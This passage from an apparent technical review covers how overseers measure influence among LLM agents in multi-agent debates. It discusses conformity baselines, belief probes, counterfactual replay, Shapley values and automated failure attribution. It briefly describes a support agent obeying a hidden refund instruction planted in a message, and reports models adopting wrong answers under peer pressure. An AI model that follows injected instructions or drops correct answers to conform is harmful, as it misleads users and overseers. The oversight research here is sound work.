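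Some of these cases must be noise. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o identical questions three times on another test, 22.4% of answer pairs disagreed. An agent can therefore keep its answer when alone and change it in the next call by chance, which would wrongly count as conformity. The subtraction is the safer measure of the group's overall influence, while the labels help an overseer choose which cases to read.

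Conformity in this sense isn't always a mistake. Of the 960 strict cases, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 went from right to wrong, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. Conformity depended heavily on how many other agents shared the agent's answer. Among agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when alone, 68.4% gave it up when they saw that none of the other four shared it, but only 6.3% did so when three of the four agreed with them. When several personas hold the same view, an influence graph should credit the group, because no single message caused the change.

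An overseer needs a separate baseline for each model, because models differ in how often they change their answers when alone. Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see the others' answers, so the group seems to have made its answers more stable. An overseer who compared that 47.8% with GPT-4o's baseline of 37.0% would infer that the group had made them less stable.

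### When the change happens

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked for the moment at which an agent changes its mind. They put 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety to groups of three agents, each group running on copies of one small open model. In the solo condition, the agents had the same number of rounds without one another's messages. The researchers picked out the responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut off its written reasoning at various points, and made it answer at once. When they cut the reasoning off at the very start, the agent had read the round's message but written nothing. This is how often it already gave the answer it would eventually change to:

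| Model | After reading the other agents | Thinking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes during debate, then, the new answer was available before the agent wrote any reasoning. The reasons that followed may have elaborated the answer without producing it. If the night-light Chair behaves in the same way, its explanation about the Lawyer's advice comes too late to show what moved it, and a probe between reading and writing would be better evidence. The pattern is weaker in Llama, and in every model a good share of the changes took shape only during the writing. (The route inside the network also varied: blocking attention to the messages removed all their measured influence in two models but only 80% in Qwen.)

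The researchers also tested answers and reasoning separately. On Qwen, seeing only the other agents' answers multiplied the listener's odds of adopting the answer by about 1.8, while seeing only their reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. But the reasoning doesn't have to be good to have this effect. Hao and colleagues tried to talk models into a wrong answer in 500 cases, selected because GPT-4o looked susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.8% of the time when another agent merely asserted it was correct, 78.2% when the agent added generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it gave a plausible wrong argument. The generic text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lowering adoption from 23.8% to 11.8%. An arrow in an influence graph therefore shows the overseer that a message influenced this listener, but not whether its argument was sound.

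As the agents influence one another, their agreement becomes weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues expressed this as a number of effective independent voters. For three agents it is

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. If they err independently, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate brought n down to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents thinking alone. By that point the three agents offered little more than one opinion.

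### Influence that passes through other agents

A persona can also influence a listener through a third agent that repeats its point. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measured this in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. The researchers took the links for five networks from real Twitter data, wrote 55 policy statements, and used four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some runs had one persuader arguing for the statement, and others added a second who argued against it. The researchers ran each combination twice, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

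After every round, the software probed every agent except the persuaders. The exposure log recorded the author and receiver of each message, and whether a persuader's point had come directly or through another agent. The researchers then fitted an equation of this form to the data:

change in b = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error.

Each x is the number of messages of one type, such as direct messages from the first persuader, that an agent saw in the round. Each β is the estimated change in b for one more message of that type.

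With two persuaders, each direct message was associated with a small shift towards its sender's position, of 0.0025 to 0.0055 for the persuader in favour and 0.0037 to 0.0069 for the one against, depending on the model. The researchers estimate that over ten rounds these shifts add up to 0.16 to 0.26 of the scale for the persuader in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 for the one against. Messages relayed by other agents generally had weaker effects. Relayed points against the statement were associated with shifts of 0.0004 to 0.0053 towards the persuader who had made them, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro these shifts were about as large as those for direct messages. This result is less secure, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for differences between networks and topics, and regained it only when they also allowed for each agent's previous position.

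In a committee of advisers, the log should record where a point came from as well as who delivered it. If the Lawyer merely repeated what the Sceptic said, an influence graph showing only the last step would attribute all the influence to the Lawyer.

In the runs with one persuader on GPT-4o, 53.4% of the listeners moved towards the persuader and ended on its side, but the number of its messages they had read hardly predicted their shifts. The study had no solo baseline, so some listeners might have moved anyway. An agent that is already changing its mind may also follow or answer different people, which changes what it reads next. The researchers therefore report associations and do not claim that the messages caused the shifts.

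Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of the listeners' changes of position. Only 0.18% of the listeners' messages stated a reversal of view, 0.11% a hardening and 12.4% a softening. Comparing only the first and last probes would also miss many changes. With two persuaders, 57.8% of the listeners on GPT-4o started out neutral and then moved back and forth. An influence graph for such a debate needs a probe after every round and arrows labelled by round, or opposite movements will cancel out.

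### Status, personality and forgotten roles

Calling a persona "the Lawyer" may give its messages more influence. Batra and colleagues tested this by introducing the sender of a message as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. A strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of the listener adopting the sender's answer by about 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Being introduced as a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. On all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a sender with no description. Adding "usually right about product safety" to the Sceptic's introduction could therefore change its influence more than giving it an impressive title.

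Presenting another agent's text as the listener's own earlier answer also raised the odds in favour of that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. If a system stores a summary of the debate as the Chair's own notes, whichever persona's argument gets into the notes may gain influence simply because they are labelled as the Chair's.

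A persona's personality affects how easily it is persuaded. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a list of beliefs and a level of open-mindedness, rating both the strength of each belief and the open-mindedness from 1 to 5. More open-minded agents changed their beliefs more often when given counter-arguments, although GPT-4o-mini remained resistant to persuasion throughout. Agents were more persuasive when their own list contained the belief they were arguing for, and even more so when they held it strongly. An Advocate whose prompt says it believes in the lamp may therefore be more persuasive than one whose prompt only tells it to argue for the lamp.

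Bilgin and colleagues also conclude that larger opposing groups have more influence, but their figures support this only in some cases. In debates about professional ethics, a Phi-4 agent changed its belief 35% of the time against one opponent and 47% against four, while a Llama-3.3 agent's rate fell from 15% to 8%. On factual questions, all three models changed less often against three opponents than against one.

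A persona may also change position because the model stops playing it properly, which researchers call persona inconstancy. According to Hao and colleagues, Baltaji and colleagues (2024) separated this from conformity by comparing agents' private answers before and after a discussion with what they said during it. If the night-light Advocate switches to "hold", the Sceptic may have persuaded it, or the model may have slipped out of the role and given the answer it would give without a persona. The probe would give the same result in both cases. In the social networks with two persuaders, the average position ended up close to the view that the model gave with no persona and no conversation, which could fit either explanation. An overseer can help tell these apart by asking the model for that default view and by adding a probe about the persona's aims. An Advocate that now favours holding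 the lamp but still wants it in the shops by 1 March is probably still in its role.

### Whether the probe alters the answer

The wording of a probe can change the position it is supposed to measure. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own earlier answers, with no other agents involved. It changed 8.8% of them when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". An overseer should therefore use the same neutral wording before and after each message and in the solo runs.

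The text just before the probe can also affect the result. When Batra and colleagues inserted a neutral sentence, repeated many times, between what Qwen had read and the forced answer, the gap between debate and solo thinking stayed about the same. When they instead inserted the model's reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap shrank from 43 points to 4.6. If a probe makes the agent write at length before answering, the writing may therefore change the position being measured.

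A probe does not affect an agent's later turns if the software questions a copy of the agent and then discards the copy. But some designs reuse the answer. In *Belief Cascades*, each listener received a persona description based on its current belief score, so a reading of 0.75 could become an instruction to agree somewhat with the statement. The belief lists that Bilgin and colleagues used are also part of the prompt, so a newly measured strength would influence the next turn if the software wrote it back to the list.

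None of the four studies compared the later turns of probed agents with those of unprobed agents. An overseer could do this by running the system with and without the probes and counting how often it reaches each decision, but with only 20 runs of each, a change of 25 percentage points could still be due to chance.

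## Re-running the conversation with one message changed

Counterfactual replay restarts a run from a recorded point with one message changed and compares the outcomes. It can test whether the company would have released the lamp without the Sceptic's message, whereas a belief probe can show only that the Chair changed its mind after that message. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, survey ways of judging what each step of an agent's run contributed. They treat replay as stronger evidence than signs of progress during the run or links showing that a later step drew on an earlier one.

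### Restoring a decision point

As in AGDebugger, the software restores the agents to a decision point, such as the Sceptic's turn, and continues from there with a different message, or with none, until the Chair decides. Instead of comparing a single pair of runs, it does this many times with the changed message and many times with the recorded one. The effect of the message is

effect = P(hold | recorded message) − P(hold | changed message).

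The runs with the recorded message are needed even though the overseer already knows that the Chair held the release, because the Chair might not hold it every time. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) therefore re-runs the original action as often as each alternative. Even with random sampling turned off, a model can answer the same input differently. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gave models exactly the same input twice and found that one answer was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of cases for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes such differences to rounding in the arithmetic, which varies with how many requests a hosted service processes together. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can repeat a run exactly.

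As with the solo baseline, detecting small effects takes many runs. Twenty runs of each kind are enough to detect a fall in the hold rate from 80% to 20%, but detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes roughly 140.

More runs don't help if the software fails to restore something that affects the result. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls a re-run exact when the recorded trace contains everything that affects what happens next. If the advisers read only the conversation and the file of test reports, and the software restores both, the remaining error is random variation. The trace can omit a random choice, such as which customer complaints a tool picks, as long as the software makes that choice again by the same random process. This adds noise but doesn't bias the result.

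Hidden state is anything else that affects the run but that the software neither restores nor redraws. Suppose a colleague adds an overheating test to the file after the original run. In a replay without the Sceptic's message, the Lawyer would open the new file, find no gap and say nothing. The Chair would release the lamp, and the Sceptic would look indispensable only because the file had changed. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues want the trace to include the agents' stored memories, every choice about who speaks next, and the inputs, outputs and versions of all tools. They assume a system has hidden state unless its developer can show otherwise.

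Re-runs can also repeat the actions of tools that affect the outside world. If the Lawyer emailed the factory during the original run, every re-run would send another email. Shah excludes such tools and uses stand-ins that return reproducible results. The stand-ins fail if the changed message leads an agent to make a new request, because the trace contains no reply to it.

The overseer must also choose which of the later agents to re-run. Yang and colleagues keep all the other messages unchanged and re-run only the agent that combines them, while Chen and colleagues re-run every later agent. The choice matters when one persona influences another. Suppose the Lawyer had opened the file only because the Sceptic mentioned a missing test. If the Lawyer's recorded message stayed in place, deleting the Sceptic's would change nothing, because the Chair would still read about the gap. If the Lawyer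 were re-run too, it might never open the file, and the lamp would go on sale. Re-running only the Chair measures the Sceptic's direct effect on the Chair, while re-running every later agent also includes the Sceptic's effect through the Lawyer.

### What to put in the message's place

The simplest change is to delete the message, but deletion also makes the Chair's context shorter, and models can react to that. Yang and colleagues checked for this in a set-up that resembles a panel of advisers. One agent assigned five roles suited to a scientific or mathematical problem. Five agents played the roles without seeing one another's work, and an integrator read their messages and wrote the final answer. The researchers then ran the integrator with all five messages, with one of them deleted, and with that one replaced by neutral text of the same number of words. If F, R and N are the integrator's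 success rates in these three conditions, then

F − R = (F − N) + (N − R).

F − N is the effect of the message's content, and N − R is the effect of having some text in that position. For a group of messages that had earlier seemed helpful despite their wrong answers, F − R was 25.5 percentage points and F − N was 20.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content, but an overseer who relied on deletion would have overstated the content's effect by 5.5 points.

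A message with a wrong answer can still help, because the integrator also reads its reasoning. In one problem about rolling metal, a message contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm but stated 1.73 mm as its answer. The other four messages also gave wrong answers. The integrator got the problem right in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages and in none of 20 runs without this one. With a different wrong message removed instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20 runs. An overseer who looked only at which personas had agreed with the final answer would have missed both the helpful message and the harmful one.

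Large effects in a first round of replays are often partly luck. Yang and colleagues selected 73 wrong messages that seemed to have helped Gemma and ran each comparison 20 more times. They confirmed 34, whereas they would have expected at most 11 to 21 false confirmations, depending on the estimation method. On average, the new effects were 0.35 times as large as the original estimates. The result depended partly on one of the five sets of problems, and the evidence for gpt-oss was weaker. If a display picks out the most influential message from dozens, the overseer should re-run that comparison before trusting the size of the effect.

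### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

An overseer may want to measure the influence of a whole persona rather than one of its messages. Leave-one-out does this by removing only that persona and measuring how the outcome changes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use it to train pairs of models in which a Thinker reasons about a maths problem and a Solver answers it. The Thinker's contribution is the score the two achieve together minus the score the Solver achieves alone. This can be negative, since some Solvers do better without help. The method can't measure the Solver's contribution, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. The night-light Chair has the same problem, so leave-one-out can compare only the three advisers.

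Suppose that in replays the Chair holds the release with probability 0.2 when neither the Sceptic nor the Lawyer speaks, and 0.8 when at least one of them does. The Advocate makes no difference. With all three present, the hold rate is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 whichever one the software removes. Leave-one-out therefore gives each persona an influence of 0, even though the three together raise the rate by 0.6.

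The Shapley value avoids this by also looking at smaller groups. Let v(C) be the probability that the Chair holds the release when only the personas in group C speak, and let n be the number of personas. The Shapley value of persona i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every group C without i, of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i added) − v(C)].

Here |C| is the number of personas in C, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The last bracket is what i adds to the group. The factor before it is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The formula is thus an average over orders, and with three personas it is easy to write them all out:

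| Order of joining | Advocate adds | Sceptic adds | Lawyer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate, Sceptic, Lawyer | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Advocate, Lawyer, Sceptic | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sceptic, Advocate, Lawyer | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sceptic, Lawyer, Advocate | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lawyer, Advocate, Sceptic | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lawyer, Sceptic, Advocate | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.3** | **0.3** |

Whichever of the Sceptic and the Lawyer joins first raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3. The three values sum to 0.6, the difference in the rate between a panel with all its advisers and one with none. *SAVOIR* (2026), which applies the method to single utterances in a dialogue, lists this sum among the Shapley value's attractive properties. Personas that contribute identically also get equal values, and a persona that never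 changes anything gets zero.

An equal split can still hide what the overseer most needs to know. Keep the rate at 0.2 with neither the Sceptic nor the Lawyer and at 0.8 with both, and vary only what happens when one of them speaks alone:

| How the two messages combine | Hold rate with only one | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each adds separately | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
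| Both are necessary | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, but if the Lawyer's message turns out to be mistaken, the right response depends on the row. Without that message, the Chair would still hold the release 80% of the time in the top row but only 20% of the time in the bottom row. Leave-one-out values show this difference, so a display should give both the Shapley value and the leave-one-out value for each persona.

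The Shapley value also needs more runs. Three personas form eight groups, counting the empty one, so 20 runs of each make 160 runs. Ten personas form 1,024 groups, or 20,480 runs. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on teams of four or five specialised agents with their own personas, with some teams led by an orchestrator. Leave-one-out found the agents that mattered most about as well as methods that try many groups, at between a twelfth and a half of the cost. But the scores were averages over 100 tasks, and in a single decision leave-one-out can miss two personas that both make the same point. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also raises this problem of redundant agents, but proposes computing Shapley values from a single trace without re-runs.

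Lu and colleagues also found that an agent's apparent importance depends on what replaces it. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, they scored how evenly influence was spread across an orchestrator's team, from 0 (all on one agent) to 1 (equal shares). The score was 0.58 when they removed agents, and 0.93 when they kept each agent's role and ran it on a different model. Removing an orchestrator can stop the whole system, and some researchers count a stopped system as a score of zero. The orchestrator then gets credit for keeping the conversation going, which is not the same as influencing what it decides. (Asking a model to imagine the removal is cheaper but did not reliably match the real thing.)

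The result also depends on the chosen outcome. Lu and colleagues found that an agent in a medical team could improve the accuracy of the diagnosis while making the team's ethical behaviour worse. The night-light Advocate scores zero if the outcome is "hold or release", but probably gets all the credit if the outcome is whether the plan aims for 1 March, since nobody else mentioned the date.

### Redrawing a message with Causal Agent Replay

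Shah designed Causal Agent Replay for developers who want to know which step made an agent fail. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so a developer who blamed it would fix the wrong thing.

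The software treats a run as a chain of causes, changes one link and lets everything after it happen again. It offers five interventions. Shah describes them for a single agent, but they carry over to a persona's decision point:

| Intervention | What the software does | In the night-light run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Has the agent act again from the same context | The Sceptic takes its turn again |
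| Change the action | Forces a particular action or message | The Sceptic writes "No objections" |
| Change the observation | Replaces what a tool returned | The file contains an overheating test |
| Change the context | Edits the history the agent reads | The Sceptic never sees the Advocate's deadline |
| Change the policy | Switches to another model from that point on | Another model plays the Sceptic and the agents after it |

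Resampling means having the same model generate the message again. The method is based on it because nobody has to decide what to write instead. If the outcome often changes, the original result depended on what the agent happened to write that time.

The difficulty is that redrawing one message also redraws every later one. Suppose we leave the Lawyer out of the night-light run, and the Sceptic finds the missing test in only half of its attempts. In the recorded run, the Sceptic found it and the Chair held the release. The table gives the hold rate for two kinds of Chair. One always holds if it reads about the missing test and always releases if it doesn't. The other holds with probability 0.8 if it reads about the missing test and 0.2 if it doesn't, as before.

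| Messages redrawn | Consistent Chair | Variable Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate, Sceptic and Chair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sceptic and Chair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chair only | 1 | 0.8 |
| None (the recorded run) | 1 | 1 |

Redrawing the Advocate's message cuts the hold rate from 1 to 0.5, as much as redrawing the Sceptic's does, even though what the Advocate writes makes no difference. The rate falls because the Sceptic has to look for the gap again and misses it half the time.

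Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule. The software finds the last step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by an amount whose confidence interval excludes zero. After that step, the outcome no longer depends on chance. The rule correctly picks the Sceptic when the Chair is consistent. Given enough runs, it would pick the Chair when the Chair is variable, because the Chair's last choice could still have gone the other way. That result would be true, but the overseer still wouldn't know which adviser mattered.

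The results appear in an interactive report. One panel shows the trajectory, with a green and red bar at each step for the shares of good and bad outcomes when the software redraws that step. Another shows each step's effect with its 95% interval and highlights the point of commitment in gold. The report also displays the context the agent read at that point. In the support example, this context includes the hidden instruction, so the developer can see what the agent was responding to.

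When a failure requires more than one step to go wrong, the software estimates Shapley values. It keeps a group of steps as recorded and regenerates the rest. It adds steps to the kept group in randomly sampled orders, because trying every order would take too long. A persona outside the group still speaks but writes a new message, unlike in the worked example above, where it was silent.

Shah tested both methods on artificial three-step processes with known causes. In one, the middle step settled the outcome, and the point-of-commitment rule identified it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The outcome was always bad with both steps kept as recorded and bad 9% of the time with both redrawn, so the true total effect was 0.91. Since the two steps contributed equally, each should have received 0.455 and the remaining step nothing. The software gave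 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which sum to 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time overcounted, as leave-one-out does in the "both are necessary" row above. The test shows that the estimator recovers the right numbers when the causes are simple and planted, but it did not use real persona conversations, where nobody knows the true influence of each message.

### Comparing a message with others from the same persona

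The difference between two hold rates in the table of redrawn messages measures an adviser's influence better than the fall from the recorded outcome does. With the variable Chair, the hold rate is 0.8 when the Sceptic's message is kept and only what follows is redrawn, and 0.5 when the Sceptic's message is redrawn as well. The recorded message therefore raised the hold rate by 0.3 compared with what the Sceptic would typically have written. For the Advocate, both rates are 0.5, so the difference is 0.

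Chen and colleagues call this difference the advantage of a message. If h is the context the agent read, a is the message it wrote, and R is the outcome (here 1 for "hold" and 0 for "release"), then

A = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h].

E stands for the average over many continuations. Their method, C3, estimates the advantage at each decision point by having the same agent write several alternative messages from the same context. It runs each alternative through to the final outcome a number of times and compares its average with the average of the others. With equal numbers of runs, the estimate for alternative j is

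Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − (the mean of Q̂ over the other alternatives),

where Q̂ⱼ is the average outcome after message j. Suppose the overseer takes the Sceptic's recorded message and has the model write three more. Two of the four mention the missing test, and after four continuations each, the hold rates are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. If the recorded message is one of the two that mention the test, its advantage is 0.75 − (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.33, close to the true 0.3.

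Deleting the Sceptic gives a different answer. Without any message from it, the Chair would hold with probability 0.2, so deletion credits the recorded message with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The extra 0.3 is the value of having the Sceptic on the panel at all: with a typical message from it the rate is 0.5, and with none it is 0.2. Chen and colleagues regard this extra amount as a bias, because it comes from putting the later agents in a situation that never arises when the Sceptic is present. They prove that

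|bias| ≤ (range of V) × (total variation distance).

V is the expected outcome given what a later agent reads. The total variation distance measures how much deleting the message changes the likely contents of that agent's context, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, V ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If the Sceptic never writes an empty message, the distance is 1, so the bias is at most 0.6. More runs give a more precise estimate of the biased value, but they don't bring that value closer to the advantage.

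The bias is the same for every message the Sceptic might have written at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank against each other. But it can differ between the Sceptic and the Lawyer, which matters to an overseer comparing personas. Chen and colleagues measured it for the opening agent on 150 maths questions, in a chain where one agent plans a solution, another carries it out and a third checks it. On the 52 questions where the opening message strongly influenced the answer and the alternatives led to different success rates, the average absolute bias was 0.20. The bias was positive on some questions and negative on others, so its signed average was only 0.02. Part of the 0.20 must be random variation, since each question had a limited number of runs. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder gave results they couldn't distinguish from those of deleting it.

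Whether the difference is a bias depends on the overseer's question. Suppose the Sceptic always reported the missing test. Every alternative would then lead to a hold rate of 0.8, and the advantage of its message would be zero. Yet without a Sceptic (and still with no Lawyer), the company would usually release the lamp. The advantage compares the effect of this message with the effect of what the persona usually writes. To decide whether the panel needs a Sceptic, the overseer has to remove it, though the result then describes a panel without one. C3 also can't detect the effect of anything that all the alternatives share. If the Advocate's prompt makes it argue for release every time, its arguments could be very persuasive and still have no advantage over one another.

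### How well repeated measurements agree

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a chain of two agents, a Reasoner that plans how to solve a maths problem and an Actor that solves it. At each of 100 decision points, the Reasoner's model wrote four alternative plans. To get a reference ranking, the researchers ran each plan to the end 16 times and ranked the four by success rate. C3 ranked the same plans using four separate runs of each. The researchers also trained a critic, a model that predicts how good a plan is from its text, on runs from 400 other decision points.

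The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the 79 points where all the methods produced a ranking, the correlation with the reference was 0.69 for C3 and 0.29 for the critic. A second reference, from another 16 runs per plan, had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 was close to the best result that could be expected against this reference. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap. Running the alternatives was therefore much more reliable than predicting their value, at least for short chains and problems with a checkable answer.

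The rankings are less reliable in longer conversations. For each workflow, the researchers split the runs that varied the opening message into two halves and compared the rankings from each. The correlation was 0.64 for the chain of two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. When two agents took two turns each, it was 0.46, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the drop. In the chain of ten, the opening agent only restates the problem, and the alternatives to its message differ little in their effect on the answer, so the replays there measure mostly noise.

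The overseer can estimate this noise in advance. With n alternatives, c runs of each and a variance of σ² in the outcome after a given message, the variance of an estimated advantage is

σ²n / (c(n − 1)).

For a Chair that holds with probability 0.8 or 0.2, σ² is 0.16. Four alternatives with four runs each give a standard error of √(0.16 × 4/(4 × 3)) ≈ 0.23, so an advantage of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 50 runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.07, but measuring a single message then takes 200 runs. Each run covers only the conversation after that message, so early messages take the most computation to test.

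Zhang tested the reliability of such estimates by computing them twice for a single agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each of 172 turns, the software ran the recorded action and four alternatives 16 times each, then did the same with new random seeds, for 27,520 continuations in total. The sizes of the effects agreed fairly well between the two sets (Pearson correlation 0.736), but their order agreed much less (rank correlation 0.330). This can happen when a few effects are large and most of the others are too small to rank reliably. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

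Agreement was better among turns from the same run, with a median rank correlation of 0.600, although Zhang could compute it for only 29 of the 43 runs. An overseer usually compares messages within one conversation, so this figure is more relevant. It still doesn't justify a display that lists ten messages in order of influence without showing which differences could be chance.

A replay that reverses the outcome can also make a message seem more important than it was. Zhang took 30 failed runs, used various scores to pick a turn in each, and replaced the action there with the alternative that had done best in a first set of continuations. For two of the scores, this raised the success rate in a second set by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action. Picking turns at random under the same procedure raised it by only 3.33 points less, and the interval for that difference included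 zero. If rewriting the Sceptic's message turns "hold" into "release", the overseer should also try rewriting the other advisers' messages before concluding that the Sceptic's mattered more than theirs.

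## Tracing a decision back through one recorded conversation

Sometimes the overseer can't re-run the conversation and has only the recorded run to work from. The provider may have withdrawn the model, or the trace may be too incomplete to restore. Researchers have developed two ways to assign influence from such a record. In one, a language model reads the trace and names the agent and step responsible for a failure. The other follows the content of the decision back to the agents that supplied it.

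### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define responsibility with a thought experiment. Take a run that failed and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. Keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was a decisive error. Let τ be the recorded run, let τ(i, t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected, and let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake is decisive if

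Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

When several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the decisive error. Suppose that in the night-light run, the Sceptic and the Lawyer had both opened the file and overlooked the missing test, the Chair had released the lamp, and it had overheated. Correcting either adviser's message would have led the Chair to hold the release. Both mistakes therefore qualify, and the Sceptic's counts as the decisive error only because the Sceptic spoke first.

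Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. All the tasks were questions with known answers. Three experts read the logs and identified the agent and step responsible for each failure, along with the reason, which took 84 hours in total. At first they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed these until they agreed.

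The labels are thus expert opinions about what a correction would have done, and experts disagree more about long runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120.

### How often a model finds it

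Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures with GPT-4o as the judge. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. The figures below are averages over four conditions: short and long logs, each with and without the right answer in the judge's prompt.

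| Procedure | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best score for identifying the agent and the best score for identifying the step come from different procedures. A judge that sees the whole log can compare the agents but has trouble finding one step in a long text, and did worse than random choice at finding it. The two scores can also differ because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a judge gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong message from that agent. Naming the right persona would be enough to identify the message in the night-light run, where each persona speaks once, but would leave six messages to check in a six-round debate.

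All three procedures found almost none of the decisive steps in the longest logs (93 to 130 steps). They can still narrow down which steps to read. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the experts' choice 43.1% of the time. Totals over many runs were more reliable than single verdicts. All three procedures correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the 58 logs. These judges are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know which persona causes the most failures than to an overseer who has to explain one decision.

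### The results of 2026

Newer methods make the judge work out how the steps depend on one another before it names the one responsible. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first prompts a model to list suspicious steps. The software links an earlier step to a later one if the model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then picks a first suspect and examines the steps linked to it. For each linked step, a model writes a corrected version of the run up to that point and predicts the final answer. The step's score is how much closer correcting it brings the predicted answer to the right one, once everything before it has been corrected. Because the model predicts the answer, nobody has to re-run the agents, but the software needs the right answer to compute the scores.

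*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a failure without knowing the right answer. The software finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back the information that step used. A model then marks where errors enter this information, spread and disappear. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This narrows the possible causes to at most four steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

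Both teams tested their methods on Who&When:

| Method | Judge sees the right answer | Right agent: short logs / long logs | Right step: short logs / long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | No | 26.0% / 32.8% | 15.3% / 8.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | 44.8% / 20.7% |
| DCFA, best model for each kind of log (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | 53.2% / 24.1% |
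| Error propagation, GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | No | 66.7% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 32.8% |

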